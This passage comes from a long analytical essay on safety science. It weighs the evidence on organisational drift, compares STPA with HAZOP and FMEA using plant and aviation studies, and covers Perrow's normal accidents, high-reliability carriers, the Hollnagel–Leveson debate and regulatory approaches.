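Krasnovsky ran a demonstration application eight times, for about three minutes each. Scripts introduced faults, changed the caps, and split, merged or replaced components. A simple monitor that ignored changes to the components could make only 129 of the 362 required assessments, and got 80 of them fully right. A monitor that kept track of the changes made 304, all correct. A version that used plain percentages did just as well as one with more elaborate mathematics, so the improvement came from the record-keeping.

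The second experiment measured how 11 components shared a computer's processing time. In each of 250 pairs of runs, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processing time between components in one run and left the other alone. One detector monitored each component's share of the total, and the other monitored the logarithms of the ratios between shares.

Both detectors picked up all 250 shifts. The one using ratios was faster in 207 pairs, slower in three and tied in the rest, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. It also raised nine false alarms in the untouched runs, while the other raised six. When Krasnovsky made the ratio detector strict enough to raise only six, its lead fell to about 39 seconds.

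Unlike any study of a human organisation described here, this experiment has both a baseline and a comparison group. But Krasnovsky caused the shifts on purpose, so the results show that a monitor can detect gradual movement, not whether software tends to drift when its engineers are short of time or money. Krasnovsky acknowledges that the monitor does not measure organisational pressure.

The experiments also did not locate the boundary of safe operation. The caps on retries were administrative limits, and Krasnovsky has not shown that a service is more likely to fail once it exceeds them. The second experiment did not measure how far each shift was from causing trouble. Even a correct early warning may not help much. Krasnovsky cites another software study in which services spent less time missing their performance targets after earlier intervention, but the reduction was inconclusive.

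### Comparing work with its own past

Defenders of the idea of drift can reply that people inside an organisation can look for it before an accident by comparing how they work now with how they used to work. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes this for hospitals. Investigators would use electronic medical records to find out how common a practice has been over time before calling it a deviation. If most nurses skip a certain check on most shifts, the nurse who skipped it before an accident was following the hospital's normal practice.

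Using staff records removes some of the hindsight, because staff made them before anyone knew how things would turn out. Where records are poor, an outsider may notice what staff no longer see. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* suggests that patients could identify drift in hospitals. Most patients have not had years to get used to a ward's habits, but this also means they may not know what the ward was like before.

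Comparing a system with its past can show that it has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. When Alaska Airlines lengthened the time between its routine checks, mechanics did every job tied to those checks less often, including greasing the jackscrew. Someone comparing the two schedules would have found a long list of these jobs, with no sign of which one could bring down an aircraft. To pick out the jackscrew, they would have needed to know how fast its threads wore and what happened when the threads gave way.

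Some changes are improvements, too. A crew that drops a pointless procedure has changed its practice without becoming less safe. Barkett and colleagues suggest that learning can be partly distinguished from normalisation by what prompts an organisation to revise its rules. A revision suggests learning if it follows new safety information and normalisation if it follows a competitor's moves.

Their test would detect an organisation that relaxed a rule whenever a rival got ahead. But it might have missed the drift at NASA before *Challenger*, because each decision to accept more O-ring damage followed new evidence from flights and tests. Comparing the damage with the original design would have been a better check.

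A comparison with the past is therefore most useful when somebody has also written down a limit and the reason for it. Railways already have such a limit, since a train either passes a stop signal or doesn't. Researchers could follow several groups of drivers for some years, record how they respond to warning signals, and check whether the groups whose habits change most later pass more stop signals. They would not need to wait for a collision, and the results could contradict the theory.

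## Whether control analysis finds more than older methods

Drift is hard to test because researchers seldom know in advance where the boundary of safety lies. Leveson's approach is easier to test in one respect. STPA, her method for finding hazards before an accident, lists ways a system could become unsafe, and researchers can compare that list with what an older method finds in the same system.

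Three older methods come up most often. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a tank bursting, and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component could fail and trace the effects upward to the whole system. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is common in chemical plants. A team of five or six specialists under a leader goes through the design and asks what would happen if the process deviated from it, for example if a pipe had no flow.

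Leveson argues that methods based on failures miss accidents in which every part works as designed. She rates HAZOP more highly than fault trees because it covers deviations as well as failures.

### HAZOP and the fertiliser plant

In *Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry* (2019), Chahal and Mohammed of the engineering contractor Fluor describe an incident that they think HAZOP could not have foreseen. At a gas terminal, pumps sent liquefied natural gas from a storage tank to a ship at a jetty about 1.5 kilometres away. When the ship signalled an emergency, valves at the jetty closed within five seconds. This raised the pressure in the pipes, so a surge protection system opened a valve to dump the liquid into a drum. The drum filled almost at once. To stop it overfilling, a second system closed the valves leading to it, which cut off the surge protection.

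Both systems had worked as intended. Chahal and Mohammed blame the oversight on how companies conduct HAZOPs, but they did not test whether STPA would have caught it.

Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas ran such a test on the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. They call it a blind study in the abstract of their 2022 paper, which MIT publishes. Leveson describes the design in more detail and considers the study the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her, so neither the study nor her praise of it is independent.

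An experienced team carried out the HAZOP before the plant opened, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team recommended 436 actions but did not notice a missing requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close whenever a reactor called the methanator shut down automatically. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire at the plant.

A team of STPA specialists then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant began operating. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrections that the plant had worked out only afterwards. According to Leveson, the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the system less well.

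This is a good result for STPA, but the design favoured it. Before the STPA team started, the HAZOP had already missed the fault that the researchers used to compare the methods, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that fault. A fairer test would include plants where STPA came first, and count what each method had missed when something later went wrong. Leveson reports that both methods found problems such as blocked valves, and she lists the kinds of problem that HAZOP handled badly. She does not say whether HAZOP found anything that STPA missed.

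The missing valve closure also looks like something a HAZOP could have found, since many of the 436 actions concerned interlocks and alarms. The study shows only that one expert team overlooked it, not that the method could not have found it.

### Twenty experts and an engine shutdown

Aviation regulators carried out a broader evaluation. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report on a project in which about 20 experts learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems. The experts came from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. The lead author, Thomas, had also worked on the fertiliser study, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA.

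The aircraft systems had already passed the usual safety assessments. One of them shuts down an engine that sticks at high thrust while the pilots are trying to stop on the runway. Shutting down an engine this way would be dangerous in flight, so the analysts asked what could make the software treat a flying aircraft as one on the ground with a stuck engine.

vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, describe three design flaws that could make software shut down both engines. The first required two failures and the second required one. The third required none: it arose from the interaction of three systems if the pilots moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

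The participants then learned that both engines had shut down on certified aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018 because of flaws that matched the STPA findings. Neither event caused an accident. In 2018 the aircraft landed but got stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines, and mechanics found no broken part.

As with the fertiliser plant, STPA was judged by whether it found a fault that the usual methods were already known to have missed. But part of the evidence is stronger here. In 2014 Fletcher, of Rolls-Royce, published an STPA analysis of a similar engine control system that had already flown for two years. The analysis identified 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour and led to several late design changes. Thomas and Van Houdt say that the later shutdowns, on aircraft whose makers had not used STPA, happened just as it had predicted. Hindsight can't have shaped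 the analysis, because it came before the shutdowns. But Thomas and Van Houdt don't say how many of the 30 causes have led to trouble in service, so we can't tell how often STPA raises a false alarm.

Most of the project's formal findings come from a survey of the participants. All of them said STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about automation, 87 per cent thought it should become part of safety assessment, and 75 per cent expected it would. Sixty-nine per cent said it would catch the flaws of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, and a quarter did not answer that question. The percentages are consistent with a group of 16 people, so each person would account for about six percentage points.

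These are the opinions of people who had just taken a course in the method. The project also had no group that spent the same time re-examining the systems with fault trees. Fresh experts may find something new whenever they re-examine a system, so the new findings may not all be due to STPA.

Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge several limitations:

- The participants were those who could spare the time, did not cover every relevant background, and did not speak for their agencies.
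- The exercises were small, and nobody applied STPA to a full certification project.
- An STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and has limited success without one.

Their report also summarises 60 uses of STPA in aviation, nearly all of them favourable. In one, MIT and the US Air Force compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method, on a drone that avoids other aircraft automatically. The older method missed about three-quarters of the known scenarios. It entirely missed five of nine types of unsafe coordination, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the scenarios, and it missed 55 per cent of the scenarios in the other four types. But the scenarios came mostly from STPA itself, so the comparison could not show much about what STPA had missed.

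### A comparison by outsiders

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) noted in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA. Their own team came from universities in Sweden and Austria and a testing consultancy. They compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes the car if the driver does not respond.

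Sulaman had analysed the system with STPA in an earlier study. Beer then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at Sulaman's results. Neither analyst had a time limit, and the two analyses took about the same time. The team matched up the hazards from both analyses and sorted them into errors of components, software, people, interactions and the system as a whole. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

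One reason may be that Beer used a version of FMEA adapted for software, which covers incorrect behaviour as well as breakage. One entry describes a software defect that prevents the switch from automatic to manual braking. Leveson says attempts to extend the older methods to software have not succeeded in practice, but this version did reasonably well.

With only one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the skill of the analyst. There was also no later accident to check the results against. Leveson complains that published comparisons with HAZOP often set experts in the older method against beginners in STPA, and use very simple systems. Her complaint partly applies to this study, because Sulaman had done the STPA analysis partly to learn about the method, and the team assumed a simple version of the car's object detection. But most companies would also be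 beginners. If STPA does better only when experts use it, companies have to count the cost of finding or training those experts.

The evidence so far supports adding STPA to older methods more than replacing them with it. In a 2021 trial that Thomas helped to run, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and called STPA a suitable complement to the commission's existing work.

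### Why Leveson distrusts probabilities

STPA does not rank dangers by likelihood, so it can't tell a manager with a limited budget which are most likely. FMEA at least gives each failure a score. In the collision study, Beer rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three numbers. The braking defect scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125.

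Such scores can look more precise than they are. An attacker imitating one of the car's sensors could also cause a crash, but this risk scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 because Beer thought an attack very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues concede that the score is misleading in cases like this. They also define the detection scale so that 5 means easy to detect, but give high scores to defects that are hard to detect.

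Leveson's objection is more basic. Engineers can measure how often valves wear out, but software doesn't wear out. It causes losses by doing what its developers intended in circumstances they did not foresee, so it has no comparable failure rate to measure. Design mistakes raise the same problem. Everyone at the Moerdijk chemical plant thought a runaway reaction was impossible, so anyone asked for its probability would have put it close to zero.

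Suppose, for example, that a tank bursts under high pressure only if a relief valve and an automatic shutdown both fail. If each fails independently 1 time in 1,000, a fault tree gives a 1 in a million chance of a burst. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a design mistake defeats both devices, the chance of a burst rises to slightly over 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times as high. Better data on the valve would hardly change that figure.

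This is a good reason to distrust a figure that leaves out design mistakes, but a weaker reason to give up probabilities, since the example relied on a rough probability to show that the mistake was the main danger. A software flaw is either present or absent, but the conditions that trigger it occur with some frequency. An airline could use flight records to estimate how often pilots move the thrust levers fast enough to shut down both engines. It would have to know about the flaw first, and STPA can help find it.

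Without probabilities, a long list of scenarios is hard to rank. Leveson, Thomas and two colleagues used STPA to study how American medical laboratories exchange test data, and found hundreds of unsafe actions and scenarios. They looked for shared causes, such as gaps between the agencies that oversee the data, and ended with 12 recommendations. This approach follows Leveson's advice to fix the systemic causes that contribute to many accidents. It makes the list manageable, but someone still has to decide which of the 12 to do first. A 2021 MIT thesis by Gregorian and Yoo proposes ranking STPA's findings by how effective the available safeguards are, instead of by likelihood. That avoids guessing at probabilities, but it could give a rare danger the same priority as a common one. Older methods also produce long lists, such as the 436 actions from the HAZOP.

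The evidence on whether STPA saves time is mixed. The fertiliser study found STPA much quicker than HAZOP, while Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference from FMEA. L3Harris, an American defence company, reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times as fast as standard techniques. STPA may sometimes be faster because it starts from a few hazards and analysts can stop once they find an effective fix, whereas FMEA starts with every possible failure. But these figures leave out the time it takes to become good at STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large projects. Leveson acknowledges that researchers still need to compare the costs of STPA and HAZOP.

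They know even less about whether different analysts would reach the same results. Thomas and Van Houdt say that practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the engine control system, but give no figures for how closely those practitioners agreed. The older methods also depend on the analysts' skill, so the useful question is which method's results suffer more when the team is ordinary, and none of these studies answers it.

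### Hopkins's defence of Reason

Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University challenges the theory behind STPA. In a 2023 essay, he argues that Leveson and Dekker misread the Swiss cheese model and so made their own ideas look newer than they were. He wrote the essay for a volume in honour of James Reason, who had influenced his own work, so he is not a neutral judge either.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson wrote that Reason had "reinvented the domino model" with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. Hopkins replied that the two models use different ideas of cause. The fall of the first domino is a sufficient cause, because it is enough to bring down the row if nothing else changes. In Reason's model, each hole in the cheese is a necessary cause, because the accident would not have happened without it, but no hole is sufficient on its own.

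The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows the difference. Even with the crewman asleep, an officer who stayed to watch the doors, or a warning light on the bridge, would probably have prevented the accident. The crewman's absence did not cause those other defences to fail, so the accident was not a chain in which each failure caused the next.

Hopkins is right about this, and right to reject Leveson's claims that Reason's model assumes a single root cause, focuses on human error, discounts the organisation and leaves out causes that arose years earlier. Reason introduced latent conditions to deal with these matters. Wong and Pawlicki also see a major difference between the two models, though they class both as linear. Leveson had accused another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, of attacking straw men, and Hopkins says she attacked one herself when she criticised Reason.

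Dekker's criticism, in *Safety Differently* (2015), is more philosophical. He traces the Swiss cheese model to the world view of Descartes and Newton, in which large effects need equally large causes and human error needs no further explanation. Hopkins answers that Newton's third law concerns forces, and that a small cause can have a large effect, as when a light pull on a trigger kills someone. People who use the Swiss cheese model also look for the causes of errors, such as a badly lit dial.

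Dekker doubts the value of looking back at accidents, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators need to find out what would have prevented the accident, not predict the future, and that hindsight helps with this even though it distorts judgements of blame. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the old problem of where to stop tracing causes. Hopkins concedes that any accident has infinitely many necessary causes, and recommends concentrating on those that somebody can control. McDonnell Douglas could have used that test to justify concentrating on the baggage handler who closed the DC-10's door.

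Hopkins finds nothing wrong with STAMP, the theory behind STPA, and calls it "very similar" to Reason's model. The best reply in Leveson's own work is her analysis of Moerdijk, where a protection system worked as designed but trapped gas in the reactor by closing an outlet. The slices in Reason's model can stop a hazard or let it through, but the model doesn't represent a defence that increases the danger when it works as designed.

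Hopkins could answer that the bad design was a latent condition and that closing the outlet was a necessary cause. That would preserve his account of causes, but the image of a hole would fit poorly, because a hole is a gap in a defence and this defence was in place. Wong and Pawlicki point to another difference, that STAMP can show causes running in both directions. Managers may write a flawed procedure partly because workers have not reported the unsafe acts that would have revealed the problem, and the procedure then leads to more unsafe acts.

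STAMP therefore differs less from Reason's model than Leveson suggests, particularly in how it treats organisations. Its main addition is practical. An engineer using the Swiss cheese model would ask how each defence might fail. With STPA, the engineer would also ask what happens if a defence works but at the wrong moment, as happened at both Moerdijk and the gas terminal.

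## Whether safety comes from design and enforcement or from adaptation

At Moerdijk and at the gas terminal, safety equipment helped cause the trouble. The sociologist Charles Perrow collected many such cases, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) repeat one in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. In 1966 part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted because a piece of zirconium, which engineers had added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

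Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Researchers who spent time on aircraft carriers thought well-run organisations were evidence against this. Leveson believes better design can prevent many of the accidents Perrow thought unavoidable, while Dekker and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel rely more on the people doing the work to adapt.

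### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It classifies systems by two properties.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has this property, because a problem in the first process can affect the second. An assembly line mostly doesn't, because a fault in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with one near the end.

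Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack to absorb it. The steps have to happen in a fixed order and can't wait. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can teach the class.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* includes a chart of systems, from which these examples come:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
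|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand why. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small failures can combine in ways that baffle operators and spread before anyone understands them. He called the result a system accident, or a normal accident, because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare.

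Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and made things worse. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thought the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours later had not looked at the problem afresh.

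Perrow doubted that better management could solve this, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central command, since there is no time to consult and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires operators to make decisions themselves, because only they are close enough to make sense of odd combinations of small failures. He therefore argued that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

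Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. This definition excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on bad management. It may also exclude Three Mile Island, since he wrote in the encyclopedia article that the company's staff "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents."

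This weakens the theory more than it weakens the case against building such systems, because a country deciding whether to build a reactor has to allow for bad managers as well as bad luck. A good safety record is also weak evidence that such systems are safe. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the other conditions at Bhopal had also been present.

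### Aircraft carriers

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) looked for organisations that do dangerous, complicated work and hardly ever have a serious failure. These became known as high-reliability organisations. They studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* describes the researchers' time on the carriers.

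An aircraft carrier seems unlikely to operate safely. Jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are young and inexperienced, half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes in about 40 months. Nobody on board knows every task needed to keep the aircraft flying, and much of what the crew knows is not written down.

The ship's arresting gear shows how they manage. A landing jet catches a cable with its tailhook. Four engines control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the jet's weight. The hook can tear out if the setting is too heavy, and the jet can roll off the deck if it is too light. Teams in different compartments set the engines, and up to a dozen people elsewhere listen for mistakes.

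In April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* completed its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant about a million settings. There was no record of a wrong setting that had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years. The Navy did not document cases in which people caught a wrong setting in time, so we don't know how often that happened.

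Carriers also seem to avoid Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flights if they see certain dangers, without asking a superior. Sailors are not punished if they are wrong. Rochlin and colleagues thought even the high turnover helped, because constant teaching made people re-examine their routines instead of growing complacent.

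Later researchers tried to turn such observations into advice. The Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals* lists five principles: sensitivity to operations, preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, resilience, and deference to expertise.

Naval flying has become safer. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these figures don't account for the number of flights, and some of the improvement came from engineering. As well as changing its organisation, the Navy angled its flight decks and introduced a system of lenses to guide pilots in to land.

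### Were the safe organisations doing something easier?

Dulac, Marais and Leveson think both schools went wrong. They object that Perrow considered redundancy as the only engineering remedy. He was right that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks, but engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks. They also don't have to foresee every accident, because a ship needs lifeboats whatever causes it to sink.

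This is not quite fair to Perrow, who did recommend redesigning systems to make them simpler and more loosely coupled. In 2012 he praised modular designs, in which a failure in one module can't spread to the rest. He and Leveson differ mainly over how much would be lost in such a redesign. Perrow expected it to be massive and inefficient, citing Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Neither side gives figures for what redesign would cost across an industry.

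Their reply to the carrier researchers is stronger. They argue that the organisations in those studies were safe because their work was loosely coupled and well understood, as Perrow would have predicted. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves noted that controllers stay well within the limits of what is possible. In peacetime, a carrier can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and a colleague later wrote that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing."

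NASA could not say that about the space shuttle. It had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, including some with backups. At any time, over 3,000 waivers also allowed the shuttle to fly with possible problems that engineers had not fully resolved. Insulating foam had been coming off the fuel tank for two decades without anyone fully understanding why, and NASA would never have launched the shuttle if it had waited to understand everything.

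How well redundancy works also depends on the kind of system. It works for the arresting gear partly because different teams set its engines. But a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three oil plugs.

Dulac and colleagues overstate their case in places. They call aircraft carriers simple and safe when arguing that the cases support Perrow, but elsewhere say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. They also don't address what Rochlin and colleagues reported about coordination. The crew may understand the machinery well even though no one person understands how all the work fits together.

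The argument here also risks being circular. If researchers infer that a system is loosely coupled because it is safe, no safe system could count as evidence against Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is a case where design and adaptation are hard to separate as explanations for safety. Perrow says it was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became feasible, which suggests that design made it safer. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, instead credits people who can adapt to changing situations. Both could be right, though a federation of controllers has an interest in the second explanation.

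### Hollnagel and Dekker on adaptation

Hollnagel generalizes the second answer. In the approach he calls Safety-I, people study what goes wrong and try to prevent it. In his alternative, Safety-II, they study why work usually goes right. He thinks it does because people continually adjust what they do to conditions that those who designed the system and wrote its procedures didn't foresee. These adjustments usually lead to success and occasionally to an accident, so a manager who suppresses them to prevent accidents will also lose much of the success. Hollnagel would rather monitor the adjustments, encouraging them when they seem to help and limiting them when they don't.

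Dekker (2014) makes a similar case in *Employees*, which asks whether companies should see workers as a problem to control or a solution to harness. He describes a wildlife surveyor in Australia whose safety rules required a hard hat and long sleeves even in treeless fields, though this clothing can cause heat stroke. He also cites the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, in which people who broke the rules survived and people who obeyed them died.

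Dekker cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found that fatal accidents were more common where fewer incidents were reported (a correlation of −0.82). He suggests that workers may stop reporting problems when their bosses don't want bad news. If so, the figure is a good reason not to judge safety by the number of reports, but it doesn't show that workplaces with fewer rules are safer.

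Dekker finds a deeper reason to rely on local judgement in complexity theory. He and his colleagues argue that a complex system generates its own structure without an outside designer, and that different people see different parts of the truth because nobody inside the system knows the whole. Dekker and his colleagues want accident investigators to collect conflicting accounts instead of settling on one official story, because the variety is a source of resilience.

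Dekker warns that a long run of success can persuade experts that a risky method is safe, and that exceptional skill often goes with taking greater risks. He recommends a balance between bureaucratic rules and safety that workers manage themselves.

### Leveson's Safety-III

Leveson (2020) attacks Hollnagel's approach in *Safety III*, calling it "a giant step backward". She says Safety-I as he describes it hardly exists. She reports that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who thought designers could foresee everything, and that engineers often keep people in a system because people can adapt. Her evidence for this is her own experience, but she also complains that Hollnagel gives almost no examples or references for what he says engineers believe.

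Her more important objection is that people can adapt only as far as the design lets them. They need to find out about a hazard in time, have accurate information about the state of the system, and have some action available that will help. In some incidents, an autopilot has compensated for a failing engine without the pilots knowing, then stopped doing so and left them too little time to work out what was wrong. The design of the Fukushima nuclear plant put electrical equipment that the operators needed in the basement, where the tsunami flooded it and left them without the means to act.

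Rasmussen wrote in 1987 that designers should make errors easy to see and to reverse, and Leveson credits the idea to him. An "undo" button, for example, lets someone writing a document reverse a mistake.

Leveson also argues that workers can't tell from results alone whether an adjustment is safe, because the other conditions for an accident may not have occurred yet. Alaska Airlines judged its longer greasing interval by results.

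Safety-III is Leveson's name for the systems approach, including STAMP. It aims to make ordinary variation harmless and to keep the system safe even when an operator, a manager or a piece of software goes outside the expected limits. Safeguards can do this without forbidding an action. For example, a hospital's prescribing software can warn about a lethal dose and still let the doctor confirm it. Sometimes a firm limit is better even though it will occasionally do harm. Locked cockpit doors keep attackers out, but one also kept the captain out while the Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed the airliner.

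Leveson rejects complexity theory as a basis for this work. She says it suits self-organising systems whose design nobody knows, such as the weather. Systems theory suits things that people have designed, among which she includes company management and aviation regulation. The two theories also define emergence differently. Any system can have emergent properties under systems theory, but under complexity theory, as she describes it, only complex and chaotic systems can, not simple or complicated ones.

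Leveson's distinction works well for an aircraft but less well for an organisation, which can have a designer and still change in ways the designer did not intend. The Navy designed its carriers and its ranks, but Rochlin and colleagues wrote that "no armchair designer" could have laid out how all the jobs depend on one another. Crews worked that out by trial and error. By Leveson's own account, nobody planned the dangerous state that the Bhopal plant had reached, either. But Dekker's theory does not easily explain the arresting gear, where somebody sensibly decided to put the engines in separate compartments.

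### Where people can safely improvise

Leveson and Dekker each criticize a more extreme view than the other holds. Leveson writes that nobody would argue against letting operators vary how they work, and Dekker accepts that rules have saved many lives. They disagree about how to treat a departure from procedure. Dekker suggests assuming that the worker is completing an imperfect design, while Leveson would ask which hazard the departure could lead to and whether anything would prevent it.

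Dekker's assumption is safer when people can see the effects of what they do, reverse them, and keep them from spreading. The sailor's decision to stop flights on a carrier meets these conditions, because everyone knows at once that flying has stopped, it can start again in minutes, and the aircraft in the air usually have somewhere else to go. Dulac and colleagues note that the junior sailor may decide only to stop a landing, not to go ahead with one.

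That freedom would be dangerous at the gas terminal, where shutting the valves in five seconds caused the pressure surge. "Anyone may stop the work" is a good rule only if engineers have made it safe to stop. The mechanics and planners at Alaska Airlines had even less room to improvise, because the damage was hidden inside a nut and took years to appear.

Adaptation suits much of a nurse's or firefighter's work, because conditions vary and some results are visible straight away. Designed limits matter more in a chemical reactor or an aircraft run by software, where events can be too fast for people to handle or invisible to them. The aircraft carrier's methods suit stable technology that a crew can practise with thousands of times. Perrow's advice not to build a system is strongest when it could kill a great many people, engineers can't simplify it, crews can't practise with it, and nobody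 can safely stop it. Many workplaces combine several of these kinds of work. A hospital may want nurses to use their judgement about a frightened patient but not about whether an infusion pump accepts ten times the normal dose.

These categories can change. Making the boundaries of safe work visible, as Rasmussen proposed, would let people adapt safely in some places where they now can't.

### What evidence would decide

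Scott Sagan made one of the few direct comparisons between Perrow and the carrier researchers. He used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, and Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan found that rivalry between groups had made training ineffective and kept people from learning from accidents. But a defender of high-reliability theory could reply that none of those events set off a nuclear explosion. The dispute is partly about whether to judge the system's safety by its near misses or by the absence of a catastrophe.

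A better test of Perrow's theory would rate many plants for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records. It would also need to compare plants with similar management, or bad managers could account for any difference in accidents. Perrow mentions a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported his theory. More studies like it would help, especially if they defined a system accident in advance, since investigators can nearly always find somebody who could have tried harder.

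To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one aircraft carrier's training, so the crew had to finish preparing during a difficult exercise at sea. Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This suggests that safety depended on practised crews as well as on the ship's design, although the difficulty of the exercise may account for some of the extra risk.

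Hospitals could test the disagreement between Hollnagel and Leveson more directly. Some wards could use prescribing software that refuses doses above a limit, and similar wards could use software that only warns the doctor. Researchers would count the patients harmed by wrong doses under each version, and those who got the right drug too late because the software refused an unusual but correct prescription. The better choice might differ from drug to drug, depending on how quickly staff can notice an overdose and whether they can reverse it.

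## How regulators can keep up with a changing technology

Regulators can specify safe designs and procedures for a whole industry, or set a goal and let companies work out how to reach it. A hospital makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether its software should refuse a dose or only warn about it and leave the decision to the doctor.

Rasmussen saw regulation as a control loop that runs through every level of society. Legislators set the goals and weigh safety against employment and trade. Regulators and industry associations turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace. Companies fit the rules to their own equipment, and staff apply them to the hazardous process. People at each level add details that those above them could not have known. Information goes back up through work logs, incident reports, safety reviews and public opinion.

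Technology changes faster than management, and law changes more slowly than either. Rasmussen repeated a complaint that factories were applying "second generation management" to "fifth generation technology". He wrote, citing the legal scholar Michael Baram, that American regulators typically need 6 to 10 years to develop an adequate detailed rule. If a new product takes two or three years, as Leveson estimated, a company could bring out two to five in succession while regulators wrote one rule.

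How fast a regulator can learn also depends on the hazard. Small accidents at work are so common that regulators can follow the injury figures. Hotel fires and air crashes are rarer, and safety usually improves in response to the latest one. Rules for nuclear plants, like the plants' designs, have to be based on prediction.

### Prescribing a method or setting an objective

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must build or do. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* gives electrical codes as an example, because they require specific design features. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule by looking. Rasmussen thought prescription could work well in a stable society, where the people writing the rules know what equipment and tasks the rules will apply to.

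An objective-based rule sets the required result and leaves the method to the company. Rasmussen's example is the general duty clause in American workplace law, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognised hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The clause doesn't go out of date when a factory buys a new machine. People who know the machine work out the details and can revise them as they learn.

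This approach needs feedback that reaches the regulator. Rasmussen reported public concern that general rules were too loose to enforce. Governments had typically responded by requiring companies to document how they were meeting the objective and to show the documents to the regulator, local officials and the people at risk.

It also needs managers who understand the hazard well enough to choose safe methods, and regulators who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Rasmussen mentioned a marine safety official who feared that shipping would become less safe because banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, increasingly ran the ships.

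A duty to remove recognised hazards would not have helped much at the Moerdijk chemical plant, even with experts on both sides, because nobody had recognised the danger.

Rasmussen also argued that if safety becomes one of the objectives in every manager's ordinary decisions, a separate safety organisation becomes obsolete. This conclusion is harder to accept because, by his own account, those managers are under constant pressure to save money, which moves work toward the boundary of safety.

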